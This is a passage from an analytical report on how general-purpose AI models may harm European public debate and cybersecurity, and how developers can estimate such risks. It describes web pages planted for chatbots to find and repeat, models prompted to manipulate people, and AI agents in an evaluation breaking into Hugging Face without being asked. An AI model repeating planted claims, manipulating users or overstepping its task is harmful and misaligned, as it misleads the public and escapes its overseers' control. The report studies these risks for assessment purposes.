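Paired prompts are closer to normal use. A tester asks for, say, an essay in favour of one party's health policy and another in favour of its rival's, then compares the quality, caveats and refusals. Anthropic published such a test in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs. It rated Gemini 2.5 Pro as even-handed in 97% of pairs, its own Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. A Claude model graded the responses, which is a reason for caution, although a rival came first. A bigger problem for Europe is that the pairs came from American politics, where having two main parties makes it obvious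 which requests to compare. Where there are 15 parties, testers have to decide which one to treat as the counterpart of, for example, a farmers' party.

The third method leaves the judgement to the public. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall showed 10,007 Americans how 24 models answered 30 political questions. On most questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left, though Republicans saw a stronger lean. Agreement across parties makes the finding more convincing than complaints from one side. But the method measures how an answer looks to a particular public, and the same answer about gun ownership could look moderate in Denmark and radical in Texas.

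The methods give different results because each uses a different definition of neutrality. Suppose a model states that humans are warming the climate, and also writes equally good essays for and against a carbon tax. It would do well on paired prompts, but a questionnaire might place it on the left, and some voters would call it biased. More data will not settle which definition is right. A developer has to choose a standard and defend it, and would be wise to report more than one measure.

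A leftward lean is the most common finding for recent models, but it is not universal. EDMO's *Before and after the Hungarian elections* describes a test of four assistants on claims from the Hungarian campaign, in which two made opposite errors. Grok repeated false or misleading elements of Fidesz's messages in five of eight answers and made one mistake on Tisza's. Copilot made no mistakes on Fidesz's and five on Tisza's. An average of the two would look balanced, although neither assistant was. This matters for the argument that reach alone can make slant a systemic risk, because users mostly use one assistant.

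### Pages written for models to find

Outsiders with no access to the model can also influence what an assistant tells its users by publishing web pages for it to find. These pages can end up in the training data for a developer's next model or, within hours, in the results an assistant gets when it searches the web before answering.

A single web page can easily change chatbots' answers. Digital Trends describes an experiment in which a BBC journalist spent about 20 minutes on a blog post that claimed the journalist was the world's best hot-dog-eating technology reporter. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI summaries were repeating parts of the story, though Claude was not. Political campaigns already use the method openly. Dustin Lloyd, a candidate in Missouri, found that chatbots barely reflected the campaign's priorities, published a page of questions and answers, and saw the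 chatbots' descriptions change.

The best-known covert attempt is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages and attract few human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of answers. Later that year, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, reported a much lower figure. The four chatbots tested repeated disinformation in 5% of answers and referred to the network's sites in 8%, often with a warning that the claim was disputed.

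Much of the gap probably comes from the questions. NewsGuard chose stories it knew the network had pushed, and some of its prompts assumed the falsehood was true or asked for an article promoting it. It also sells data on false stories to AI companies, so it stands to gain from a high figure. Alyukov and colleagues think the explanation is "data voids", subjects on which reliable outlets have published little or nothing, so an assistant that searches for them finds the propaganda.

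The hot-dog experiment supports this explanation. Nobody had written about the subject before, so the fake page had no competition. Flooding the web with false claims about the war in Ukraine is much less likely to work, because thousands of newspapers cover it. Developers face the greatest risk with new parties and local candidates, which assistants already handle badly. A false story about a mayor in a small Slovenian town might need only one page, and might need to convince only a few hundred people.

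### Do answers and opinions become more alike?

If many people get their explanations from a few models, they may begin to write and think more alike. There is good evidence of this in text, moderate evidence in single opinions, and almost none in whole societies.

Jiang and colleagues, in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), found that models from different companies often give very similar answers even to open-ended requests. Some of this similarity carries over to the work of people who write with a model. In Doshi and Hauser (2024), readers rated stories as better when the writers could ask a model for ideas, but those stories resembled each other more. Padmakumar and He (2024) found a similar narrowing in argumentative essays written with a model trained on human feedback, but not with the version without that training, so the cause may lie partly in training choices that a developer can change.

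A writing assistant can change its users' opinions as well as what they write. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), 1,506 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant that favoured one answer. Those who used the assistant wrote more in favour of that answer, and their own views, measured afterwards, had also shifted towards it. If millions used that assistant, their opinions should move closer together.

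Nobody has shown that assistants have narrowed the range of opinion in any country. People argue with relatives, read other things and switch between products, and two assistants can differ as sharply as Grok and Copilot did on the Hungarian campaign. Convergence needn't lead to the centre, since the Dutch chatbots sent voters to two parties that were far apart. Societies also had shared sources long before chatbots, when whole countries watched the same evening news. No published study measures whether assistants narrow the range of opinion more than whatever they replace, which a developer would need to know.

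### News publishers lose readers

The evidence that AI summaries take readers from news sites is stronger, although the most dramatic figures need careful interpretation. According to AI News Dashboard, search traffic to publishers fell by a third in 2025, and executives expect it to fall by another 43% within three years. The 43% is a prediction by 280 news executives, although Santamato's *El uso de la IA para acceder a las noticias está creciendo* presents it as a calculation by the Reuters Institute. The 2025 fall was measured, but AI summaries may not explain all of it, because Google also changes how it ranks pages and sent more visitors to breaking news in the same period.

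Browsing records give more direct evidence of whether AI summaries reduce clicks. In March 2025 Pew tracked the searches of 900 Americans. They clicked on a search result in 8% of visits where Google showed an AI summary and in 15% where it did not. However, Google tends to show summaries for questions that a few sentences can answer, and people might have clicked less on those anyway. Comparing French publishers' traffic with that of their neighbours could be a better test, because in March 2026 France was the only country in the Reuters Institute's large survey where Google had not introduced the summaries.

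People who use chatbots for news seem more willing to click through to sources than critics assume. In the Reuters Institute's 27-country data, only 4% of all respondents often or always go from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% from search. But since only 9% use chatbots for news, about four in ten of those users say they click through regularly. This share is self-reported, and the true one may well be lower. In the newer survey, 17% of people who use AI for news said they had used it to read paywalled articles, though the researchers could not tell whether they had succeeded.

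The harm to public debate would come later, if publishers lost income along with readers and had to cut reporters. That is plausible, but newspapers were cutting staff long before AI summaries, and no study has yet separated the effect of the summaries from that of older causes. Local papers and those in languages with few speakers have the fewest readers to lose. If they closed, assistants would have even fewer sources for the questions they already answer worst, and a planted page would face less competition.

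## How do these models affect the security of information systems across Europe?

AI models have made cyberattacks faster and cheaper, and since at least August 2026 some attackers have used AI agents to do much of the work of breaking into systems. The attacks that British authorities have described mostly exploited simple weaknesses that long predate the models, such as default passwords. The evidence on security is firmer than the evidence on public debate because break-ins leave traces that investigators can examine. But investigators can rarely tell from those traces whose model the attacker used, which is what a developer most needs to know.

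### What counts as cyber offence

The Code's full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines cyber offence as risks from "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". Its examples are automatically searching for vulnerabilities, writing code that exploits them, providing support during an attack, and extending the attack to more targets.

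It would be a mistake for a developer to test its model only on hard tasks, such as finding unknown flaws in well-guarded software. The definition includes the word "sophisticated", which a developer could argue excludes crude attacks on a large scale, such as an agent trying leaked passwords on the login pages of 50,000 town halls and clinics. But the definition also mentions lower barriers to entry and attacks on more targets.

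The Code also lists the balance between offence and defence as a source of risk, including how many people want to misuse a model and how capable they are. An unchanged model can therefore become riskier after its release, for instance if someone publishes a free tool that makes the model easier to use for attacks.

### Beginners and experts

To break into an organisation, an attacker has to find a system that is reachable from outside, find and exploit a weakness in it, and then get from there to something worth stealing or locking. Beginners usually get stuck at one of these steps. A model can supply the knowledge they lack, which increases the number of capable attackers.

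ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, quotes a warning from CERT-EU, which protects the EU institutions' own systems. CERT-EU says the latest models can combine several flaws into a working attack, which used to take deep specialist knowledge. It considers this ability more dangerous than the number of flaws the models find.

These models mainly save expert attackers time. Suppose a criminal group used to spend 30 hours on each target and now spends three (invented figures). With the same staff, it can attack ten times as many organisations, and if its success rate stays the same, it will break into ten times as many. According to Habertürk's *FBI'dan siber saldırı uyarısı*, the FBI found that an AI tool called ARTEX can take an attacker from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

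ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reported that in 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected only highly capable states to build their own AI models for attacks, and everyone else to use off-the-shelf ones. A year later, even some attackers with state-level expertise seemed to depend on other people's models. The NCSC had observed Russian hackers adapting and retraining open models instead of developing their own, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. A developer that publishes its model's files therefore can't assume that only beginners will benefit.

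### How one flaw reaches every member state

Organisations in all 27 member states run much of the same software, so one flaw can expose thousands of them at once. When a software company publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, which makes anyone who hasn't installed the fix an easier target until they do. CERT-EU found that attackers targeted 198 software products used by EU bodies in 2025, 80% more than the year before.

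Shared suppliers have the same effect. In 2025, a ransomware attack (one that locks a victim's files and demands payment) on a single Swedish IT company affected about 200 municipalities and regional authorities, according to Help Net Security's *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (2026). Nobody has publicly attributed that attack to AI. In October 2026, however, attackers used ARTEX in an attack through ConnectWise, a company whose software IT firms use to manage their customers' computers. The FBI reported attempted, not necessarily successful, logins to more than 2,250 customer environments further down the chain, which would be laborious to attempt by hand.

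Europe is poorly placed to see the full extent of such an attack. ENISA's newest assessment, from November 2026, rates the threat level in 2025 and 2026 as "substantial", according to TechCentral.ie's *AI developments and geopolitical tensions are increasing cyber threats in the EU*. InfoCom's *ENISA* (2026) adds that the EU still lacks a shared, complete and timely picture during a crisis. National incident response teams scored 54.76 out of 100 for maturity, with large differences between countries. Nearly all governments reported advanced supply chain policies, averaging 89.91, but organisations said they were generally unprepared. A developer should give more weight to what the organisations said, because their systems are the ones that would fail.

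### The attacks of autumn 2026

ENISA's annual threat report found that AI mostly played "a supporting role" in attacks on the EU in 2025, according to Professional Security's *EU Threat Landscape*. That changed during 2026. On 24 November, the UK's NCSC said it had seen a significant increase in AI-assisted attacks since September and that some had taken services offline or breached systems, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*.

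The attackers used programs that coordinate several AI agents, such as ARTEX and Cairn. Security professionals use these programs to test a system's defences by trying to break in with the owner's permission. Anyone can download them for free and connect them to a cheap open model, or to a commercial model through an illegal reseller. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security firm Infrawatch found 10,848 services running such programs on 8,105 machines. Some of those probably belong to legitimate testers, so this isn't a count of attackers.

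The FBI has described more serious results. Its November advisory mentions an attack on a South Korean financial institution that reportedly exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. On 5 December, the FBI warned that campaigns against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement had been running since at least October, with AI tools carrying out several stages of the intrusions with little human involvement. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* also cites a New York Times report that officials suspect hackers affiliated with China of using ARTEX against US government systems, including an unclassified CIA system. US agencies have not publicly confirmed this, and China denies it.

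Both agencies noticed the rise soon after free attack tools appeared. An attacker who loses access to one model can connect the same tool to another, so it is hard to say how much any one model contributed. But the tools would be of little use without capable models, so the developers of those models bear some responsibility for the rise.

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) presents the incident as a real example of the systemic risks the AI Act addresses. Nobody had asked the agents to attack the platform, so a Union-level assessment has to cover accidents during a developer's own tests as well as misuse after release.

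### Discovery is faster than repair

AI also helps defenders, who can search their own software for flaws before an attacker does. The pilot of DROMOS, a British government project that used advanced models to examine government code, uncovered hundreds of potential problems, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Software companies are even better placed, since they can check a program before they release it and attackers usually can't.

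Once a flaw is found, someone still has to confirm that it is real, write a fix, and check that the fix doesn't break anything else. Every organisation that uses the software then has to install it, and a hospital can't restart its computers whenever a supplier publishes an update. Some older products will never get a fix because their makers no longer support them.

ENISA gives an example of how much faster the first step has grown than the others. One company recorded about 80 confirmed vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 and nearly 500 in the first quarter of 2026. When it began to use tools based on the most advanced models, the number rose to about 500 a day. At that rate, the company would take about 96 days to match the total for all new vulnerabilities made public in 2025, which was more than 48,000, up 22% on the year before, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Peste 57% din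 atacurile cibernetice din 2025 asupra entităților din UE*. ENISA got the company's figures from an industry representative and doesn't name the company, so they are better evidence of an upward trend than of a typical rate.

Volunteers who maintain free software had trouble even earlier. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program built into many other products, closed their programme for reporting flaws because they could not cope with the number of reports, many of which were poor. The quality of the reports has since improved considerably, which helps but also creates work, because maintainers have to act on a larger share of them instead of dismissing them as false.

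ENISA cites industry research finding that attackers turned newly disclosed flaws into working attacks within 15 minutes, and took a median of 72 minutes to go from first access to stealing data. Much of this research comes from security companies, which sell protection against the threats it describes. But even if the true times were ten times as long, many organisations would still take longer to approve an urgent change.

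Automating the repairs would help, but defenders have to be more careful than attackers. Dave Chismon of the NCSC points out, in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, that defenders who copy attackers' methods risk breaking their own systems. An attacker whose agent crashes a server can move on to the next one, but an electricity company whose agent crashes its own server could cause the outage it was trying to prevent. The NCSC therefore recommends starting agents on low-risk tasks, such as advising a human.

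In the longer term, AI may help defenders more than attackers. In October 2025, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, predicted that AI would expose more weaknesses than organisations could handle and cause "quite a painful correction", but would eventually leave them far safer, according to The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’*. This is plausible for large companies that can afford the tools and staff, but less so for a small town that depends on a supplier with three employees.

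The transition may also be short. In July 2026 ENISA expected open models to match the most advanced ones within 9 to 12 months. A head start for defenders, such as restricted access for security professionals, therefore helps only to the extent that they repair flaws in that time. The number of member states with a national policy for reporting flaws responsibly has grown from 7 to 17 since 2024, leaving ten without one. The Commission's July action plan adds a campaign to secure critical open-source software, according to The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse*.

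### How much would basic precautions prevent?

The attackers the NCSC described in November found services that should not have been reachable from the internet, easily guessed passwords and badly configured systems, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. They did not exploit new flaws, or even known flaws that organisations had failed to fix, so faster repairs would have done little to stop them. Stronger passwords and fewer exposed services would stop much of this without any AI.

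CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025* instead recommends, above all, fixing internet-facing systems promptly. The two recommendations are compatible because they concern different attacks. CERT-EU based its advice on attacks on EU institutions and similar bodies in 2025. Determined spies are more likely than opportunistic criminals to exploit software flaws.

The NCSC's annual figures also suggest that most attackers use familiar methods. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through a public-facing application, a deceptive message, a valid account used by someone unauthorised, or a remote-access service. The 88% describes only where attackers got in, so it does not prove that basic precautions would stop almost all attacks. A public-facing application, for example, can have a still-undiscovered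 flaw that good passwords would not protect against.

A model can add risk even where neglected passwords are also to blame. The NCSC says that AI revealed these weaknesses and did not create them, but also that a weakness which might have gone unnoticed for years can now be found within minutes. This increases the probability of harm, and therefore the risk. A developer also has to assess Europe as it is, where many organisations have ignored the same advice for decades.

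### What a developer can measure

Both fields offer tests, estimates of effort and records of real events, but their weak points differ.

| Evidence | Information security | Public debate |
|---|---|---|
| Test of the model | Does it break into a practice network? | How far does a conversation move opinions? |
| Effort saved | Hours per target | Cost per voter persuaded |
| Real events | Break-ins, stolen records, downtime | Exposed campaigns, views, shares |
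| Hardest step to estimate | From practice networks to defended ones | From changed opinions to election results |

Success is easier to define in a security test than in a test of effects on public debate. Two testers with different politics will agree on whether the model obtained a protected file. They can also measure the gains for beginners and experts separately, by comparing beginners with and without the model and timing experts on the same task.

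The result still depends on how the testers set the model up. The Code requires testers to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the scenario would. After the autumn of 2026, this means connecting the model to tools like ARTEX and giving it many attempts. Testing the bare model would understate the risk, much as a single prompt can understate how persuasive a model is. ENISA suggests common EU benchmarks with simulated networks and multi-step attacks, but the EU's own capacity to evaluate models for cybersecurity is not due to be operational until 2027.

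Persuasion research has a clear advantage over security testing because it can run randomised experiments on real people. Security testers are not allowed to randomly assign hospitals to be attacked, so they use practice networks, which often lack the alert staff or the forgotten old server that would decide the outcome of a real attack.

Incident counts fill part of this gap, but the total can be a poor measure of damage. ENISA recorded 8,257 incidents in 2025, mainly from open sources. Just over half were DDoS attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding, and organisations in critical sectors call these "background noise". Financially motivated attacks made up 29% of incidents but did the most serious short-term damage. If AI doubled the number of DDoS attacks, the total would rise by about half, but the damage might barely change. One more attack like the Swedish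 one could do serious damage while adding only one incident to the total.

The counts can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. New EU rules require more organisations to report incidents, so ENISA expects a sharp increase in reports. In Britain, the NCSC received 1,831 reports in the year to August 2026, of which 80 were nationally significant. That year ended just before the rise in AI-assisted attacks, so it is a useful baseline for the following year.

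### Where break-ins and influence campaigns meet

Attacks on computer systems can also be part of an attempt to influence voters. Pro-Russian groups launched waves of DDoS attacks around European elections in 2025, and publicity about the disruption often resembled a foreign influence operation. EUISS's *Cyber resilience before accession* (2026), on countries that hope to join the EU, describes more than 16 million malicious connection attempts against electoral and government systems. The response included temporarily blocking 4,000 websites.

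A network of hijacked computers can easily produce 16 million attempts, so the number is less alarming than it sounds. An outage on an electoral commission's website doesn't change any votes when people vote on paper, but it can still do harm if it stops voters from finding their polling station. A campaign can also present the outage as proof that someone is falsifying the count, and that rumour may last for years even if the website is back within an hour.

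Stolen documents are a more direct link. In May 2017, less than two days before the run-off in France's presidential election, a large collection of emails and files from Emmanuel Macron's campaign appeared online. The campaign said that forgeries were mixed in with real documents, and there was too little time for anyone to check thousands of files before the vote. The leak clearly did not decide the election, since Macron won easily.

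A model could now help an attacker at each stage of such an operation: getting into the mailbox, searching the stolen emails for embarrassing passages in a language the attacker doesn't speak, and writing forgeries in the style of the real senders. There is no public evidence that an AI-run operation has done all of this in a European election. If a developer has separate teams assess the security and manipulation risks, both could reasonably report a low risk. The security team might rate the theft of one mailbox as a minor incident, and the manipulation team might find the forged emails no more persuasive than ordinary campaign material. Separate assessments could miss that the genuine emails would make the forgeries much easier to believe.

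## How can a developer estimate the probability and severity of such a harm?

A developer can estimate a harm to public debate by describing a path from its model to the harm, putting a range on each step and multiplying the ranges. The result will often be uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, but the exercise is still useful because it shows which missing fact matters most. For a covert election campaign, that is largely the number of voters it reaches.

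### The steps in the Code

Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a signatory works through six measures for every risk on its list.

| Measure | What the developer does | What this can supply for public debate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 Scenarios | Describes how the model could lead to the harm | Who acts, whom they reach and what changes |
| 3.1 Background information | Gathers evidence that doesn't depend on the model | Past campaigns, surveys of chatbot use, rival models' abilities |
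| 3.2 Model evaluations | Tests the model | How far a conversation moves opinion, how often answers about voting are wrong |
| 3.3 Risk modelling | Connects the scenarios to the evidence | A chain of steps from the model to the vote |
| 3.4 Estimation | Estimates probability and severity | A number, a range or a rating |
| 3.5 Monitoring | Follows the model after release | How many people ask about elections, and in which languages |

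The developer decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. "Someone could use the model for disinformation" is too vague to estimate. A more usable scenario is that a foreign contractor runs chatbots that try to persuade undecided voters to support one party during the four weeks before a parliamentary election. This scenario specifies an actor, a channel, an audience and a period, and the developer can look for evidence on each.

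For background information, the Code suggests literature reviews, market analysis, incident databases, expert panels, forecasts and surveys of the people affected. It also suggests checking training data for signs of tampering, which could reveal web pages that someone planted for models to find. Market analysis matters because a developer can't say what its model adds to a campaign without knowing what rival models can already do.

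The tests must be "at least state-of-the-art" and include open-ended exploration, so a fixed set of questions is not enough. The Code's examples range from question sets to human uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without the model.

The rules on the format of an estimate are much looser. It may be a score such as "moderate", a matrix that pairs "unlikely" with "high impact", a probability distribution, or a matrix that pairs a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. Euros are a suitable unit for a ransomware attack, but votes are more natural for an election. A developer could in principle answer with one word, but that would be hard to defend in its report to the AI Office, where it must also explain its uncertainties and its assumptions about how people will use the model.

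### A covert campaign in numbers

The following example is illustrative. Its inputs are assumptions, though the experiments on political persuasion described earlier suggest some of them.

Net votes shifted = voters × share reached × average effect × share persisting × (1 − share achievable without the model)

1. A country has 10 million voters, and 2% of them have a conversation with the campaign's chatbot. That is 200,000 people.
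2. The conversation raises support for the campaign's party by 4 percentage points, or 8,000 votes.
3. One third of the effect lasts until election day, which leaves about 2,670 votes.
4. The campaign could have achieved 70% of this with an older model, a free one or human staff. The new model is responsible for the other 30%, or about 800 votes.

If those 800 voters switch from the party's main rival, the margin changes by 1,600 votes. The margin in Poland's close 2025 run-off was about 370,000 votes.

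The 800 votes measure severity if the campaign takes place, and the developer has to estimate the probability of the campaign separately. If it thinks there is a one in four chance of such a campaign at a given election, the expected shift is 200 votes. The developer should report both the probability and the severity, because an expected shift of 200 votes could also come from a much larger campaign that is much less likely.

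Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters.

| Input | Central value | Range | Votes shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of voters reached | 2% | 0.4% to 10% | 160 to 4,000 |
| Average effect | 4 points | 1 to 8 points | 200 to 1,600 |
| Share persisting | one third | 14% to 100% | 340 to 2,400 |
| Share achievable without the model | 70% | 90% to 10% | 270 to 2,400 |

The low end of the effect is about what one model had in the American experiment, and the high end might apply to a local referendum that few people have thought about. Persistence is near 100% for a conversation on the eve of the vote, but it was 14% in the experiment with the longest follow-up.

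The result is about 6 votes if every input is at its least harmful value and 72,000 if every input is at its most harmful. Neither is likely, since the errors would all have to be in the same direction. Risk analysts usually estimate the likely range with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each input, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose that each range in the table covers 90% of the plausible values, that the inputs are independent, and that the true value of each input is as likely to be half the estimate as double it. Then 90% of the results would fall between about 60 and 7,000 votes, and the share of voters reached would account for a little under half of the uncertainty.

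Reach also has the weakest evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of laboratory studies in which AI changed people's beliefs, but says that what makes persuasive AI content widespread or harmful is poorly understood. Chen and colleagues provide a rare data point from an advertising test. They showed 8,253 Facebook and Instagram users an advertisement that offered $1 for talking to a political chatbot, and 73 of them, or 0.9%, wrote at least two messages. At that rate, a campaign that showed the advertisement to all 10 million voters would get about 88,000 conversations, less than half the number in the example, which assumes a rate of 2%. The campaign would need a more effective channel than paid advertising to reach that rate.

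### The missing discount

The formula assumes that a conversation works as well in a real campaign as in an experiment. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an experimental effect would remain outside the experiment, using the example of a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. The median answer was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%. If the same discount applied to conversations, the 800 votes would fall to about 110, with a range from 8 to 480. This discount is more uncertain than any of the four inputs in the table, and it is easy to forget because experimental results don't include it.

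The choice of discount can even reverse a conclusion. Chen and colleagues' cost comparison is the closest published precedent for the calculation here. It used the harshest discount (to 1%) for campaign videos and none for chatbots, which is why chatbots came out cheaper. With the median discount (to 14%) for both, a video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter instead of $100, and a chatbot $340 to $530 instead of $48 to $74. Equal discounts may be unfair to chatbots, since someone who chooses to start a conversation is probably more attentive than someone waiting for a music video. But a developer that reported only the published figures would make them look more certain than they are.

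### A slanted assistant in numbers

The same formula works for an assistant that slightly favours one party when people ask it about the election. Suppose 4% of the 10 million voters ask it about the election, and its answers shift their votes by half a percentage point. They keep using the assistant until election day, so the effect doesn't fade. The developer wants to know the assistant's whole effect, so it doesn't subtract the effect other products would have had.

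10,000,000 × 4% × 0.5% × 1 × 1 = 2,000 votes

That is two and a half times the result for the campaign, although the campaign's chatbot was eight times as persuasive. Fading and the available alternatives reduce the campaign's effect from 4 points to 0.4, slightly less than the assistant's 0.5, and the assistant reaches twice as many people. A weak effect can have a larger total impact than a strong one if it reaches enough additional people or is continually renewed.

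The comparison depends heavily on whether the developer subtracts effects that would have occurred anyway. Without that subtraction, the campaign shifts 8,000 votes and the assistant 2,000. If 70% of the assistant's effect would have occurred anyway because its users would have turned to a rival with the same slant, subtracting it leaves 600 votes. The dispute over whether to subtract is about when a risk is acceptable, but a developer should at least treat both scenarios the same way or explain why it doesn't.

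The 4% is cautious, given that 8% of American adults and 20% of British voters reported using chatbots for election information. The half point is a guess and would be difficult to test. A simple experiment needs about 2,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point change in an evenly split vote. Detecting half a point takes 64 times as many, or about 157,000 per group. Asking participants about their preferences beforehand would reduce both numbers considerably, but the ratio would stay the same. So a developer that tests 5,000 people and finds no effect has not ruled out a shift of 2,000 votes.

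### What the formula leaves out

Repeated conversations could make the estimate for the assistant much too low, and rival campaigns could make the estimate for the covert campaign too high.

The formula also treats each election separately. If the same assistant favours established parties in ten countries of this size, the shifts go in the same direction and total 20,000 votes, whereas ten unrelated assistants with slants in random directions would typically produce a net shift of only about 6,300. The 20,000 votes would be spread over ten elections, but an assessment "at Union level" should take into account that one fault affected them all.

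Some harms to elections don't involve persuasion. In another invented example, 1% of 10 million voters ask an assistant when polling stations close, 5% of those who ask get a wrong time, and a tenth of those misinformed arrive too late, so 500 people lose their vote. The developer needs a separate scenario for this harm because it happens through a different chain of events. Loss of trust also needs its own scenario, because it can occur without changing any votes.

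Finally, the formula counts a vote changed by a true and relevant argument the same as one changed by a lie. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by measuring two kinds of harm. "Process harm" occurs when a model tries to bypass someone's reasoning, even if the attempt fails. "Outcome harm" occurs when the person's beliefs or actions change to their detriment.

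### Testing on people

Akbulut and colleagues measured the probability and severity of such harm in nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, or read one-sided information cards. This comparison is useful because it shows what effect the model has beyond that of written information.

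The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and gave another version only a hidden goal. In the policy studies, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained such a tactic, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Yet the two versions changed beliefs about policy to a similar extent, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change. A developer that counts manipulative phrases therefore measures process harm and can't infer the effect on votes from the count.

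Results in one setting poorly predicted results in another. The model did best on investments and worst on supplements, and participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. None of the studies took place in the EU. A developer can't realistically repeat them in 24 languages for every release, but it could run them in a few member states with very different party systems. The studies also tested only conversations with the model, so they are of little use for estimating the harm from a campaign that uses a model to write posts.

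### Benchmarks and simulated voters

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, cost much less than human studies. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) considered cybersecurity benchmarks quite mature and manipulation benchmarks still at an early stage. In one manipulation benchmark, a model tries to talk another model into handing over money. Vanschoren recommends cheap tests for all models and expensive ones only for the most capable models or those meant for sensitive uses. He also suggests revising the tests every six months, because fixed tests go out of date.

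In September 2026, EuroSafeAI's index covered all four of the Code's specified risks. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* how they built it from 19 public benchmarks and tested 18 models. Because models may have seen the published questions during training, the team reworded the questions and placed them in invented work situations. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer. Seven of the nine developers had their lowest score on manipulation.

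The index is most useful for revealing poor replies that are lost in an average. When Emmerson and colleagues counted only a model's worst reply to each question, scores fell by 14 to 37 points. The worst reply matters more for misuse, since an operator can rephrase a request until the model agrees.

Manipulation was also the hardest area to test. A reviewer judged that only 16 of 24 reworded or recast questions still tested the original harm, compared with 22 of 24 for cyber offence. The scores also measure how a model responds to a request, not how its output affects votes. For example, one question asks for propaganda that would divide society by gender, and a model that writes it gets a low score even if the propaganda would persuade nobody. A developer could use such a score to judge how likely an operator is to get help from its model, but it would need another source to estimate the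 propaganda's effect.

Simulated voters are far too easily persuaded to substitute for real ones in human studies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports an experiment in which models tried to change the vote of another model that played a voter, and nearly all of them succeeded more than half the time. The 2026 update defines persuasion as a shift in "human or model opinions" and reports success rates of 82% to 99% for six models that tried to reverse attitudes. In experiments with real voters, a model changed the vote of a few people in a hundred. Akbulut and colleagues also found that the model they tested used more manipulative tactics in simulated dialogues than in real ones. A developer can use simulations to notice that a new version behaves differently from the last one, but shouldn't put the simulated success rates into the formula.

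### What usage data can add

After release, the developer can replace some guesses with counts. The Code's suggestions for monitoring include user feedback, reporting channels, searches of public forums for signs of misuse, dialogue with the people affected, and logging that preserves privacy. For public debate, the logs are probably the most valuable, because only the developer knows how many people ask its assistant about an election.

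The developer could measure this without reading users' conversations. Software could label each conversation by topic, country and language, keep the totals, discard the text and omit any group so small that its total could identify someone. The developer could then replace the assumed 4% with a measured share and see whether Estonian or Maltese users ask questions that it has never tested.

Developers can't tell from usage logs whether anyone changed their mind, so they still have to estimate the effect through experiments. The logs also don't cover the readers of a newspaper whose app uses the model, or anyone who runs a downloaded copy privately. Usage data are therefore much more useful for assessing the slanted assistant than the covert campaign.

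### Published risk models

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) presents a more complete method, developed at the research organisation SaferAI. The researchers multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each successful attempt. They estimate each factor first without AI and then with a model of a given ability.

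An attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, so modest help at each step can greatly raise the overall chance of success. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time. If a model raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the whole attack succeeds 59% of the time.

The team then applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They approached 43 security experts, nine of whom agreed to estimate the inputs for a ransomware attack on a smaller company. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

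In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of October 2025 increased the expected damage. The decreases in the other two are partly an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline. When humans and simulated experts estimated the same attack, the humans expected much larger increases, sometimes more than ten times as large. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

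Additional attempts per attacker were not the main reason for the change in risk in any of the nine scenarios, partly because the simulated experts expected attackers to worry about detection. The ARTEX attack through ConnectWise a year later had thousands of targets. That attack alone can't refute the estimates, but it is a good reason to redo them with newer models and tools.

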